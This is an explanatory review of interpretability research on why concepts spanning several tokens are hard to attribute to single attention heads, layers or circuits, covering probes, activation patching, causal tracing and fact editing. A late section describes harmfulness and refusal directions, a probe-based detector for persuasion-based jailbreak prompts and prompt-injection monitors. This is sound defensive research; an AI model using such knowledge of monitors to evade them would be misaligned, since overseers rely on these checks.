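# Why concepts that span several tokens are hard to attribute to single attention heads or circuits

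## Tokens, positions and the parts of a transformer

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internals to work out how it computes its output. They often report where the model represents a concept, such as at layer 15 or in four particular attention heads. But many concepts, such as "black hole" and "prompt injection", have names that span several tokens, and the model has to combine those tokens before it can use the concept. A result that names one layer or one head rarely shows where or how the model combined them.

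The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that is recognisable across contexts. A multi-token concept is one whose usual name takes two or more tokens. Text can also refer to the concept in other ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that a model may encounter the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", or in any of hundreds of languages, and has to connect all of these to the same thing.

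### From text to tokens

Before the model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which merges strings that often occur together in a sample of text, so the splits depend on frequency rather than meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama-2-7b splits into _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore marks a space), so neither "north" nor "east" appears as a token. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens when it is capitalized and four when it is not.

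Whether a concept spans several tokens depends on the tokenizer as well as the concept, and even a preceding space can change the split. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" is typically one token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, against Llama-2's 32,000, and can encode as single tokens some words that Llama-2 splits. Researchers can also force a split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) feed a model "table" once as a single token and once as "_ta" and "ble" to study how it joins the pieces.

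Each token occupies a position in the input, and the model keeps a separate running vector for every position. The models discussed here are causal, so the computation at a position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. If two sentences both begin "She asked about the black", and one continues with "hole" and the other with "coffee", the vector at "black" is identical in both at every layer, because the input up to that point is identical. A representation that depends on both words of "black hole" can therefore arise only at "hole" or later. Feucht and colleagues make the same point with "Space", which could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

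Causal attention prevents a model from using later tokens, but the model can still predict them from context. After "The", "E" and "iff", it may already represent the Eiffel Tower. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses prompts in which the concept is never named. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is "event horizon". The model should infer *black hole* on the way, but those words appear nowhere in the text, so there is no "hole" position to inspect.

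### The residual stream

Interpretability researchers call the running vector at a position its residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is (some older models also add a code for the position). Every layer then contains an attention block followed by an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Each block reads the stream and adds its output back in. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with a normalisation step left out:

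$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector after layer ℓ equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one component writes unless a later one cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so many components can write to it without interfering with each other.

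The additive structure makes localisation conceivable, since one can split the vector into contributions and examine what a single head added. It can also mislead, because information found in the stream at layer 15 may have been there since layer 3.

### Attention heads and MLPs

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part sets where the head looks. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position the head may look at, takes their dot products, and turns these into weights that sum to one. The output-value part sets what the head copies. It is a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, that the head applies to the vector at each source position. For a head at position $t$, with attention weights $A_{t,s}$ over positions $s$ up to $t$ and stream vectors $x_s$, the output is

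$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

Suppose a head at the position of "hole" puts a weight of 0.9 on "black". It then adds $0.9\,W_{OV}\,x_{\text{black}}$ to the residual stream at "hole", plus a small contribution from the remaining positions. The word "hole" affects the size of the "black" term through the attention weight, but not its direction. The vector at "hole" now contains information about both words, but no component has yet treated them as a pair.

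Elhage and colleagues found a bug that shows the limits of a single attention head in models with one attention layer and no MLPs. In these models, a head links an earlier word, the current word and a prediction. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head multiplies a function of the earlier and current words by a function of the earlier word and the prediction, and such a product cannot capture every three-way interaction. Larger models can avoid this, but one head acting alone is not enough.

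An MLP supplies the missing ingredient. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where σ is a nonlinear function and the intermediate vector is usually much wider than the stream. Thanks to the nonlinearity, a unit inside the MLP can respond strongly when a vector carries both "black" and "hole" and hardly at all when it carries only one of them. But the MLP works on one position at a time. As *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) puts it, the map depends only on the state of the token to which the model applies it. An obvious division of labour follows, in which attention gathers the pieces and an MLP combines them. Whether real models work that way, and in which layers, is a matter for experiment.

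### Why composition needs attention

In a standard transformer, only attention carries information between positions. Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which goes straight from embedding to prediction. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its prediction cannot depend on any word before "Barack". Even with MLPs added, the vector at "hole" would depend only on "hole" (and perhaps its place in the sentence), so it would be the same after "black" as after "rabbit". Composition, which combines several tokens' representations into a representation of the whole concept, therefore needs at least one attention step.

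This is a minimum, and it leaves the route mostly open. Several heads might move the information together, or one head might carry "black" to an intermediate position from which a later head fetches it. Even so, it implies that if someone reports that an MLP at the last token of a name "stores" the person, some attention head must already have brought information about the earlier tokens there. Otherwise the MLP could not tell this person from anyone else with the same surname.

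Some recent models also move information between positions without attention. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model in which three out of every four layers replace attention with a recurrent mechanism that compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Those layers also contain short convolutions, which blend neighbouring positions directly.

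*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module built at DeepSeek and Peking University that uses the identities of the last two or three tokens to look up stored vectors for that exact sequence in a very large table. A context-dependent gate then controls how much of the result to let in. The gate opened strongly at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", where a vector for the whole name can arrive without any attention head having combined its tokens. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such layers in blocks 2 and 15, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar lookup layer.

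For these models, the looser rule is that composition needs at least one component with access to more than one position. The strict rule holds for Llama-2-7b because it is a standard transformer. Both Feucht and colleagues and Busigin and Pinter ran experiments on this model.

### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vector while the model stays frozen. Feucht and colleagues trained probes at every layer to guess nearby tokens from the vector at one position. Such a probe can test, for instance, whether "Star" is still recoverable from the vector at "Wars". High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this warning about probing in general in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

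Activation patching gets at use, because it intervenes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the Space Needle:

- In the clean run the model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its internal vectors.
- In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
- In the patched run the model gets the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one vector, at one layer and one position, with its saved value from the clean run.

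A common score is the share of the lost performance that the patch brings back:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" were 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the score would be 0.5. Barez and colleagues caution that the score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs are nearly the same.

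One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and calls the procedure above denoising because it is used to find what restores the behaviour. The two can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer, while corrupting only one may have no visible effect.

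The choice of corrupted input matters just as much for multi-token concepts. Adding random noise to a whole name corrupts all its tokens at once. Busigin and Pinter instead compare po|or with err|or, which share their last token, so any difference must come from the first.

Identifying a circuit takes more evidence than a single patch can provide. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or internal features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model still produces the behaviour when they restrict the computation to that subgraph.

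The textbook example of attention heads working together is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models without MLPs. It uses two heads together to continue repeated text. If B was followed by C earlier, the model predicts C when B appears again. At every position, a head in the first layer writes information about the previous token, so the position of C contains information about B. When B recurs, a head in the second layer uses that information to find the position of C and copies C into the prediction. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

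### Three kinds of multi-token concept

Some multi-token concepts are ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "Northeastern" or "patrolling", which Llama-2 receives as "pat" and "rolling". The pieces are arbitrary and can be misleading, since "rolling" has nothing to do with patrolling. Such words are easier to study when the vocabulary also contains the whole word as a single token, because experimenters can use the intact word as a reference to check how the model interpreted the fragments.

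In names and idioms such as "Neil Young" and "break a leg", the token boundaries fall between real words, but nobody could work out the singer or the good wish from those words alone. The model must have stored the meaning during training. Feucht and colleagues put "patrolling" and "break a leg" in one class because both need some kind of storage. They are right about storage, but the two cases still differ, because the split in "patrolling" depends on the tokenizer, whereas an idiom's meaning goes beyond its words however the text is split. Cheng and colleagues also had names and set phrases in mind when they argued that much text is static enough to look up in a table.

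Other phrases have meanings that a reader can build from the parts, so no stored entry is necessary. One example is "youngest person", which Gong and colleagues read out of a model's internal state while it worked on a logic puzzle. The model may not even need one vector for the whole phrase, since it could keep "youngest" and "person" as separate pieces of information and use each where required. Any single vector would have to reflect word order, however. Gong and colleagues note that a plain sum or average of token vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same representation.

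The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. "Black coffee" is coffee, but one has to learn that "black" there means without milk. A programmer who has met other injection attacks can mostly work out what "prompt injection" means, while most other people can't. A phrase can also belong to more than one kind. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "Eiffel Tower" into _E, iff, el and Tower, so the model has to reassemble a word as well as recognise a name, and a claim that it represents the Eiffel Tower at some layer could concern either step.

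## What a localisation claim establishes

Even when it is clear which step a researcher means, "the model represents *black hole* at layer 15" could be any of several claims, some of which need much more evidence than others. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable at a layer | A probe that works on new prompts and beats sensible controls | Whether the model uses the information |
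| Changing that layer changes behaviour | Patching or steering at the layer, with a control intervention that lacks the effect | Which positions and components matter |
| A named position carries the concept | Patching that position alone works, and patching its neighbours does not | How the information got there |
| Named heads or MLPs compute the concept | The concept is absent from their inputs and present in their outputs, and disabling them removes it | Which tokens they drew on, and by what path |
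| Named connections compose it from its parts | Swapping one token's contribution along one connection changes the whole as predicted | Whether other connections could do the same job |

A probe alone supports only the claim in the top row. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. It places activation patching and ablation (disabling a component) on the intervention rung, and every claim below the top row of the table requires at least that level of evidence. But intervening on a whole layer may reveal nothing about its individual heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls for matched interventional tests before giving a head a label such as "the black-hole head", even if the head affects behaviour,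 has decodable contents and can be switched off and restored.

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) attributed "San Francisco" to five of the 208 attention heads in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B-it. They took a vector for the city from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal vectors into directions people can often label, and chose the five heads whose outputs were closest to it in direction. When they multiplied those outputs by −1, the model listed New York City and London among the cities of California. So the heads write something related to San Francisco, and the model's answer depends on it. But this doesn't show how the model joined "San" to "Francisco", because a head that only copies the finished concept from an earlier position would score just as well.

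A concept can also be stored in a few directions while the components that update it are spread out across the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports this for a model that tracks a changing state in two tasks, each following the rules of a small mathematical group. In both tasks, one or two directions in a 3,584-dimensional space were enough to hold the state. In one task, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. In the other, no component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and four connections together accounted for 68.7%.

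### From "decodable here" to "computed here"

A typical argument for a layer-level claim runs like this:

1. A probe can decode *black hole* from the vectors at layer 15.
2. Patching layer 15 changes whether the model continues as if the text were about black holes.
3. So layer 15 computes *black hole*.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs a premise that papers often leave unstated, that the components of layer 15 themselves combined the parts into the whole. *Position* (2026), an audit of ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, which would include this one.

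A patch at layer 15 may merely carry over a concept that the model built in earlier layers. Patching only what layer 15's attention block or MLP adds would test that layer more fairly.

The model may also finish forming the concept in later layers. A vector that holds "black" and "hole" as separate pieces of information can pass both the probing and patching tests, because the probe adds the pieces together and the patch carries both to later layers, which then combine them.

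The important position may also be different from the one the probe reads. If the probe reads the final token but later heads read the concept directly from "hole", the copy at the final token is a by-product. Patching every position at once won't show which position the later heads use.

### Two models with the same probe curve

Take a toy model with four layers and four possible inputs: "A black hole is", "A black coffee is", "A small hole is" and "A small coffee is". Let *b* be 1 if the adjective is "black" and *h* be 1 if the noun is "hole", and 0 otherwise. The model needs a value *c* that is 1 only for "black hole", and an MLP can compute it as

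$$c = \max(0,\; b + h - 1)$$

In model A, a head in layer 1 copies *b* to the noun's position. The layer-2 MLP computes *c* there, and a head in layer 3 copies *c* to "is". In model B, nothing relevant happens until layer 3, where one head copies *b* from the adjective to "is" and another copies *h* from the noun. The layer-4 MLP then computes *c* at "is". A researcher probes the last token after every layer, with "black hole" in half the prompts so that guessing scores 50%.

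| After layer | At "is" in model A | At "is" in model B | Probe accuracy, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing relevant | nothing relevant | 50% |
| 2 | nothing relevant | nothing relevant | 50% |
| 3 | *c* | *b* and *h* | 100% |
| 4 | *c* | *b*, *h* and *c* | 100% |

The probe succeeds on model B at layer 3, before the model has combined anything, because a linear probe can check whether *b* + *h* exceeds 1.5. Patching the vector at "is" after layer 3 also transfers the answer completely in both models. A researcher making the typical argument would conclude from these results that layer 3 computes *black hole*. This would be wrong for both models, because model A computes it at layer 2 on the noun and model B computes it at layer 4 on "is".

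A patch at the noun's position distinguishes Model A from Model B. The patch copies the vector at "hole" after layer 2 of the "black hole" run to the position of "coffee" in the "small coffee" run. Model A then responds as it would to "black hole", because the copied vector already contains *c*. Model B gets "hole" from the patched noun position but "small" from the adjective, so it responds as it would to "small hole".

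### What to compare the concept with

Many studies find a concept's direction by averaging the vectors for texts that contain it and subtracting the average for texts that don't. For a multi-token concept this is a weak test. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector for "black hole" is a sum:

$$x_{\text{black hole}} = u_{\text{black}} + u_{\text{hole}} + u_{\text{pair}} + \text{everything else}$$

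Here $u_{\text{pair}}$ stands for whatever the model represents about the combination beyond the two individual words. Texts about gardening differ in all of these terms and also lack the general topic of astronomy, so a probe could reach perfect accuracy even if $u_{\text{pair}}$ were zero.

Comparing "black hole" with "black coffee" cancels the contribution of "black", and comparing it with "small hole" cancels that of "hole". All four phrases together cancel both:

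$$x_{\text{black hole}} - x_{\text{black coffee}} - x_{\text{small hole}} + x_{\text{small coffee}}$$

This quantity distinguishes the two toy models, which the probe failed to do. At "is" after layer 3, it equals 1 in model A, which has *c* there, and 0 in model B, where the *b* terms cancel and so do the *h* terms. In real models, normalisation and shifting attention weights can leave a small remainder even when no useful concept exists, and "black coffee" has a learned meaning of its own, so one needs several comparison phrases.

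"Black hole" and "hole black" contain the same words, so comparing them cancels any plain sum of word vectors. The researcher has to measure the representation at the same later token after each phrase, or the comparison will mostly reflect that one phrase ends in "hole" and the other in "black". A difference at that later token shows that the representation depends on word order. The representation could still be an ordered list of two words, so this comparison works best alongside one between "black hole" and "black coffee".

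### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing

The most influential localisation claim about multi-token names concerns factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the version of activation patching used in the noised Space Needle example, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

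Meng and colleagues also restored vectors while holding the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state, and vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect. Holding attention in its corrupted state instead made no comparable difference. They therefore hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

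This is careful evidence for a claim about recall at a specific position and in a specific type of component. It reveals little about how the model combines the subject's tokens, because the noise corrupted all of them at once. The last subject token is also the first position where a causal model has access to the whole name. A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), found that attention in very early layers had a strong effect at that token in another model, GPT-J. It suggested that the model was probably "recognizing and chunking the n-gram subject name", but its experiments addressed recall and did not test that interpretation.

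Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by editing the weights with a method called ROME, which treats an MLP's output matrix *W* as a store that maps keys to values. ROME takes the key *k* from the subject's last token, finds a value *v* that makes the model give a new answer (say, that the Space Needle is in Paris), and changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v* with as little disturbance to other entries as possible. On one benchmark it produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time, which looked like strong support for the hypothesised location.

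In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it at nine layers. Many facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where the standard methods edit, but edits in those layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

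"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested several kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying a fact. The tracing effect never explained more than 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained, even when the edits used the same noised input as tracing. The paper's explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

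ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation between facts left to predict. The result also held with other measures of success, but it covers short English prompts and two models that are small by today's standards. They concluded that where information is carried and where to intervene are different questions, so a successful edit does not confirm a location. They did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

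Later work has mostly strengthened that last point. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) revisited a claim that 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads encode truthfulness. With the original, fairly crude intervention, those 16 heads clearly outperformed random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then intervened on 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head interventions matched fine-tuning the whole model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning nearly any module in any layer gave near-perfect edit success.

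The best case for localisation rests on a different measure of success, the robustness of an edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed that edits guided by output-based tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. They instead looked for the layers where facts about an athlete first become readable from the athlete's name, and edited only the MLPs there. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, those edits held up better when they rephrased the question as multiple choice or retrained the model on half of the facts. Location seems to matter more for removing knowledge than for changing one answer.

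Other evidence also supports the importance of the subject's last token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words and can attend in both directions, so that even the first token of a name has access to the rest. Tracing still identified early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and edits worked best there. The causal restriction on attention therefore cannot fully explain why that position matters. Most targets in the usual benchmark are single tokens. When targets were longer, edits failed much more often in these models than in ordinary ones, even at the right location.

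### Heads that cause the answer and heads that encode the relation

Patching finds components that change the output, and these need not be the ones that represent the concept most cleanly. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, gave two Llama 3.1 models word pairs that illustrate a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". They made a corrupted version by breaking the relation ("house → cold, eagle → small"), then patched each head's output at the last token to see which heads restored "dirty".

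They also ranked the heads without reference to the answer, by checking whether each head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, regardless of language or question format. Many heads that scored highly on this test scored low on patching. Adding French and multiple-choice prompts to the patching experiment hardly helped, since the new list of 100 top heads overlapped with the old one by 89%. The heads that encoded relations sometimes encoded the correct one even when the model answered wrongly.

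*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a larger study by the same team, covered seven relations and four models. The top heads in the two rankings were in similar layers but were mostly different heads, a difference that a claim about layers alone would not capture. In each model, at most four heads were in the top 20 of both rankings.

Steering with the causal heads gives a different result from steering with the relation-encoding heads. When the team added the outputs of the causal heads from multiple-choice antonym prompts to a prompt ending in "salty", the token that gained most was an opening bracket. When the team added the outputs of the relation-encoding heads instead, the token that gained most was "sweet", whatever the format of the antonym prompts.

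The relation-encoding heads do little to steer the model, though. With no examples in the prompt, the 2025 study got the 70-billion-parameter model to give antonyms 58% of the time using the causal heads and 2% using the relation-encoding heads. It is fair to say that patching missed heads that encode the relation, but much less clear that the model relies on them. Both studies took all their readings at the last token, so neither shows where the model assembled the relation from the examples.

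### Reading one position at every layer

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects to naming a single best layer at all. The study measured how well 35 models separate texts with and without each of seven concepts, among them credibility, causation and negation. Its score at layer ℓ is the distance between the two groups' mean vectors, divided by their typical spread:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

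The curve often has more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept per model. In GPT-2 XL, the curve for credibility peaks at layers 9 and 45 of 48, while causation has a single region that spans the entire network. Henry calls these regions concept allocation zones and states that they mark where a concept is separable, which may not be where the model computes it.

The framework's record is poor so far. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws several earlier claims and confirms none of the seven predictions. One prediction, about composition, was that early peaks would reflect individual words and late peaks would reflect combinations of words. Henry compared the directions at both peaks with the embeddings of related words and found similarities of about 0.02 at each, with no detectable difference. The comparison texts were also a problem. For moral valence, human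 raters judged that none of ten sampled pairs cleanly contrasted the concept with its absence, since both sides were morally loaded. A probe would separate such pairs perfectly but would not measure whether the concept was present.

All of these curves come from one fixed position, by default the final token. Henry lists this as a known gap and gives a safety result as an example. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction in chat models with the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The model has the whole request available at both positions.

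The online write-up *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that vectors taken at the end of the instruction form clusters according to whether the request is harmful, while vectors taken at the end of the formatting tokens form clusters according to whether the model goes on to refuse. At this second position, the vector for a harmful request that the model accepts therefore falls among those for harmless requests.

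The team then asked models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the internal vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly left it as "No". A reader pointed out that answering "No" is hardly a refusal, and the researchers agreed that their refusal direction may capture refusal words more than a decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) later also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. A researcher who had probed only the final token could have found a clean curve and labelled it "harmfulness".

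### When a layer is enough

A layer-level result is often enough to detect or steer a behaviour. A monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right time, whether the model built the concept at that layer or ten layers earlier. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness clusters into a detector that caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts on one model, where a dedicated safety classifier caught 17.8%. Su and colleagues used five heads assigned to "French" to cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85% to under 2%. Even Wang and Veitch's finding that many heads will do helps someone who only wants to steer.

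Localisation can also make training more efficient without explaining the model's behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained a Qwen model on overseers' corrections of an AI agent's mistakes. Training only layers 24 to 31, which causal tests had singled out, used 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and worked nearly as well. The remaining burden was 0.225, compared with 0.205 when training all 15 million.

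This defence is sound, but it doesn't excuse a weak comparison set. A monitor for prompt injection trained only against ordinary text may flag "fuel injection", or miss an attack that avoids both words. It needs such cases in its training and test data, and probably readings from more than one position, but not an identified circuit.

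## Where a multi-token concept is represented and how it can be read

Anyone who builds such a monitor has to decide which positions to read, and for names the usual choice is the last token. Meng and colleagues traced facts about subjects such as the Space Needle to that position, and later work on factual recall found that information about a subject accumulates there in early layers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token, but the researchers give the model the whole sentence twice and take the vector from the name's second appearance. They do this because a causal model processing the name the first time cannot use the words that come after it.

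The convention is sensible because no earlier position has access to the whole name. But it doesn't establish what the vector at the last token contains, or whether other positions also represent the concept.

### Token erasure

The model needs both words of "Star Wars", so Feucht and colleagues used linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to test whether the vector at "Wars" also contains "Star". They trained each probe on 428,000 tokens of varied text to predict the current token, one of the three before it, or the next. They then applied the probes to the subjects of factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2.

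At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other tokens, including earlier tokens of the same names, such as "Star" in *Star Wars*. The pattern held for names in Wikipedia articles and for about 80,000 words split into several tokens. The researchers call this drop erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" while it builds a representation of *Star Wars*.

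The term "erasure" may overstate what a failed probe shows, because a linear probe can miss information that the model has moved into another form. Feucht and colleagues checked that imbalances in the probes' training data did not cause the drop, but this does not rule out that possibility.

If erasure does mark the formation of a unit, one can also run the idea in reverse, by searching ordinary text for erasure and listing the units it points to. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the erasure score is

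$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe at position *t* gives to the true token at position *t* + *i*. The weight $w(t,i)$ is 1 if that token is inside the candidate sequence and −1 if it comes before the start. For example, Llama-2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "_Cal", "g" and "ary". A drop in the probability of "_Cal" at the position of "g" raises the score of the whole word but lowers the score of "g" and "ary" alone, because "_Cal" is outside that sequence. An algorithm then divides each document into the highest-scoring segments that do not overlap.

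This method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2 and about 900 for Llama-3 from 500 Wikipedia articles. About 45% of Llama-2's Wikipedia sequences were split words or named entities, compared with only 5% of Llama-3's. The highest-scoring Llama-2 sequences from a more varied set of texts included "storm", "excursion" and a row of 72 equals signs. Recall was very low, with the method finding under 2% of the split words in the text for Llama-2 and about 0.1% for Llama-3.

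These figures reflect the method more than the models. The method keeps only sequences that occur at least twice, which excludes many rare names. Llama-3's larger vocabulary also stores many words as single tokens, so its sequences tend to be longer, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Those look like plausible units but count as errors in the comparison. Nobody has an authoritative list of the units a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether the method missed a unit or the model never had it.

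### What the vector at the last token contains

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, used the model itself instead of a probe to read a name from a single vector. They took the vector at the last token of the name, inserted it into an otherwise empty input, and added one trained vector that prompts the model to write out a name. In their test set, 87% of the names take two or more tokens.

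Microsoft's small model Phi-2 reproduced 64% of the names exactly from the last token's vector alone. As a control, the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts and trained new prompting vectors for them. Exact matches fell to 9%. A name's frequency in training data predicted success better than its number of tokens.

These results seem to conflict with erasure, although the two studies used different models. The likely explanation is that the vector at "Wars" identifies the film without keeping a separate record of each token, and that the model spells out the title from what it learned in training. The model could then write "Star Wars" even if "Star" is gone from the vector. If the vector had simply kept its recent tokens, the random sequences should have done about as well as the names.

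Morand and colleagues nevertheless present their work as a challenge to the last-token view. When they also gave Phi-2 the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, and they conclude that models do not generally store the entire name at its last token. This conclusion is right about the spelling of names but less clearly so about the concepts. With the sentence available, the model can copy the name from the text. Exact matching also counts "New York City" as a failure when the text had "NYC", and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens improved the results, which is better evidence for their view because it suggests that the earlier positions hold something useful that the last one lacks.

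### Uneven activation across a span

The last-token rule suits names, which are short and have a clear end, better than concepts that run over whole clauses. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token in labelled texts and images by how closely its vector aligns with a concept's direction. In a passage that people labelled as joyful, a few tokens score far above the rest, while many others score no higher than tokens from texts without any joy.

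In one set of labelled images, the share of in-concept tokens that clearly stand out from unrelated ones rises with depth and peaks at about 0.4. We have no matching figure for text, where the labels were emotions and parts of arguments. Some of the unevenness between tokens must also come from the labels, since a span marked "joy" includes words like "the".

The practical effect is still large. The researchers compared several ways of turning token scores into one answer about whether a text contains a concept. On three text collections, the single strongest token gave F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.45 to 0.70. Averaging all tokens gave 0.28 to 0.52, and the last token of the whole text gave 0.21 to 0.45. The comparison did not test the last token of a name.

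Goldberg and colleagues trace the unevenness to attention. Suppose a head looks for a concept's direction at other positions and writes the same direction back. If $s_i$ is the concept's score at position *i*, one step of such a head gives

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j*, which grows with the product of the two scores, and λ is a positive constant. A token that already scores higher attends more to other high scorers, so it gains more, and the gaps widen from layer to layer. With enough repetition the strongest tokens even out again. The team found heads with some of this structure for every concept they studied, and disabling them narrowed the gaps more than disabling random heads did.

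The token where a concept is strongest may not be where the model composed it, because later heads may have reinforced the concept most at that token.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers must choose a concept in advance to use a probe or a concept direction. A lens avoids this by turning an internal vector into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The model normally uses this matrix only at the end, to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model represents information differently than it does at the end.

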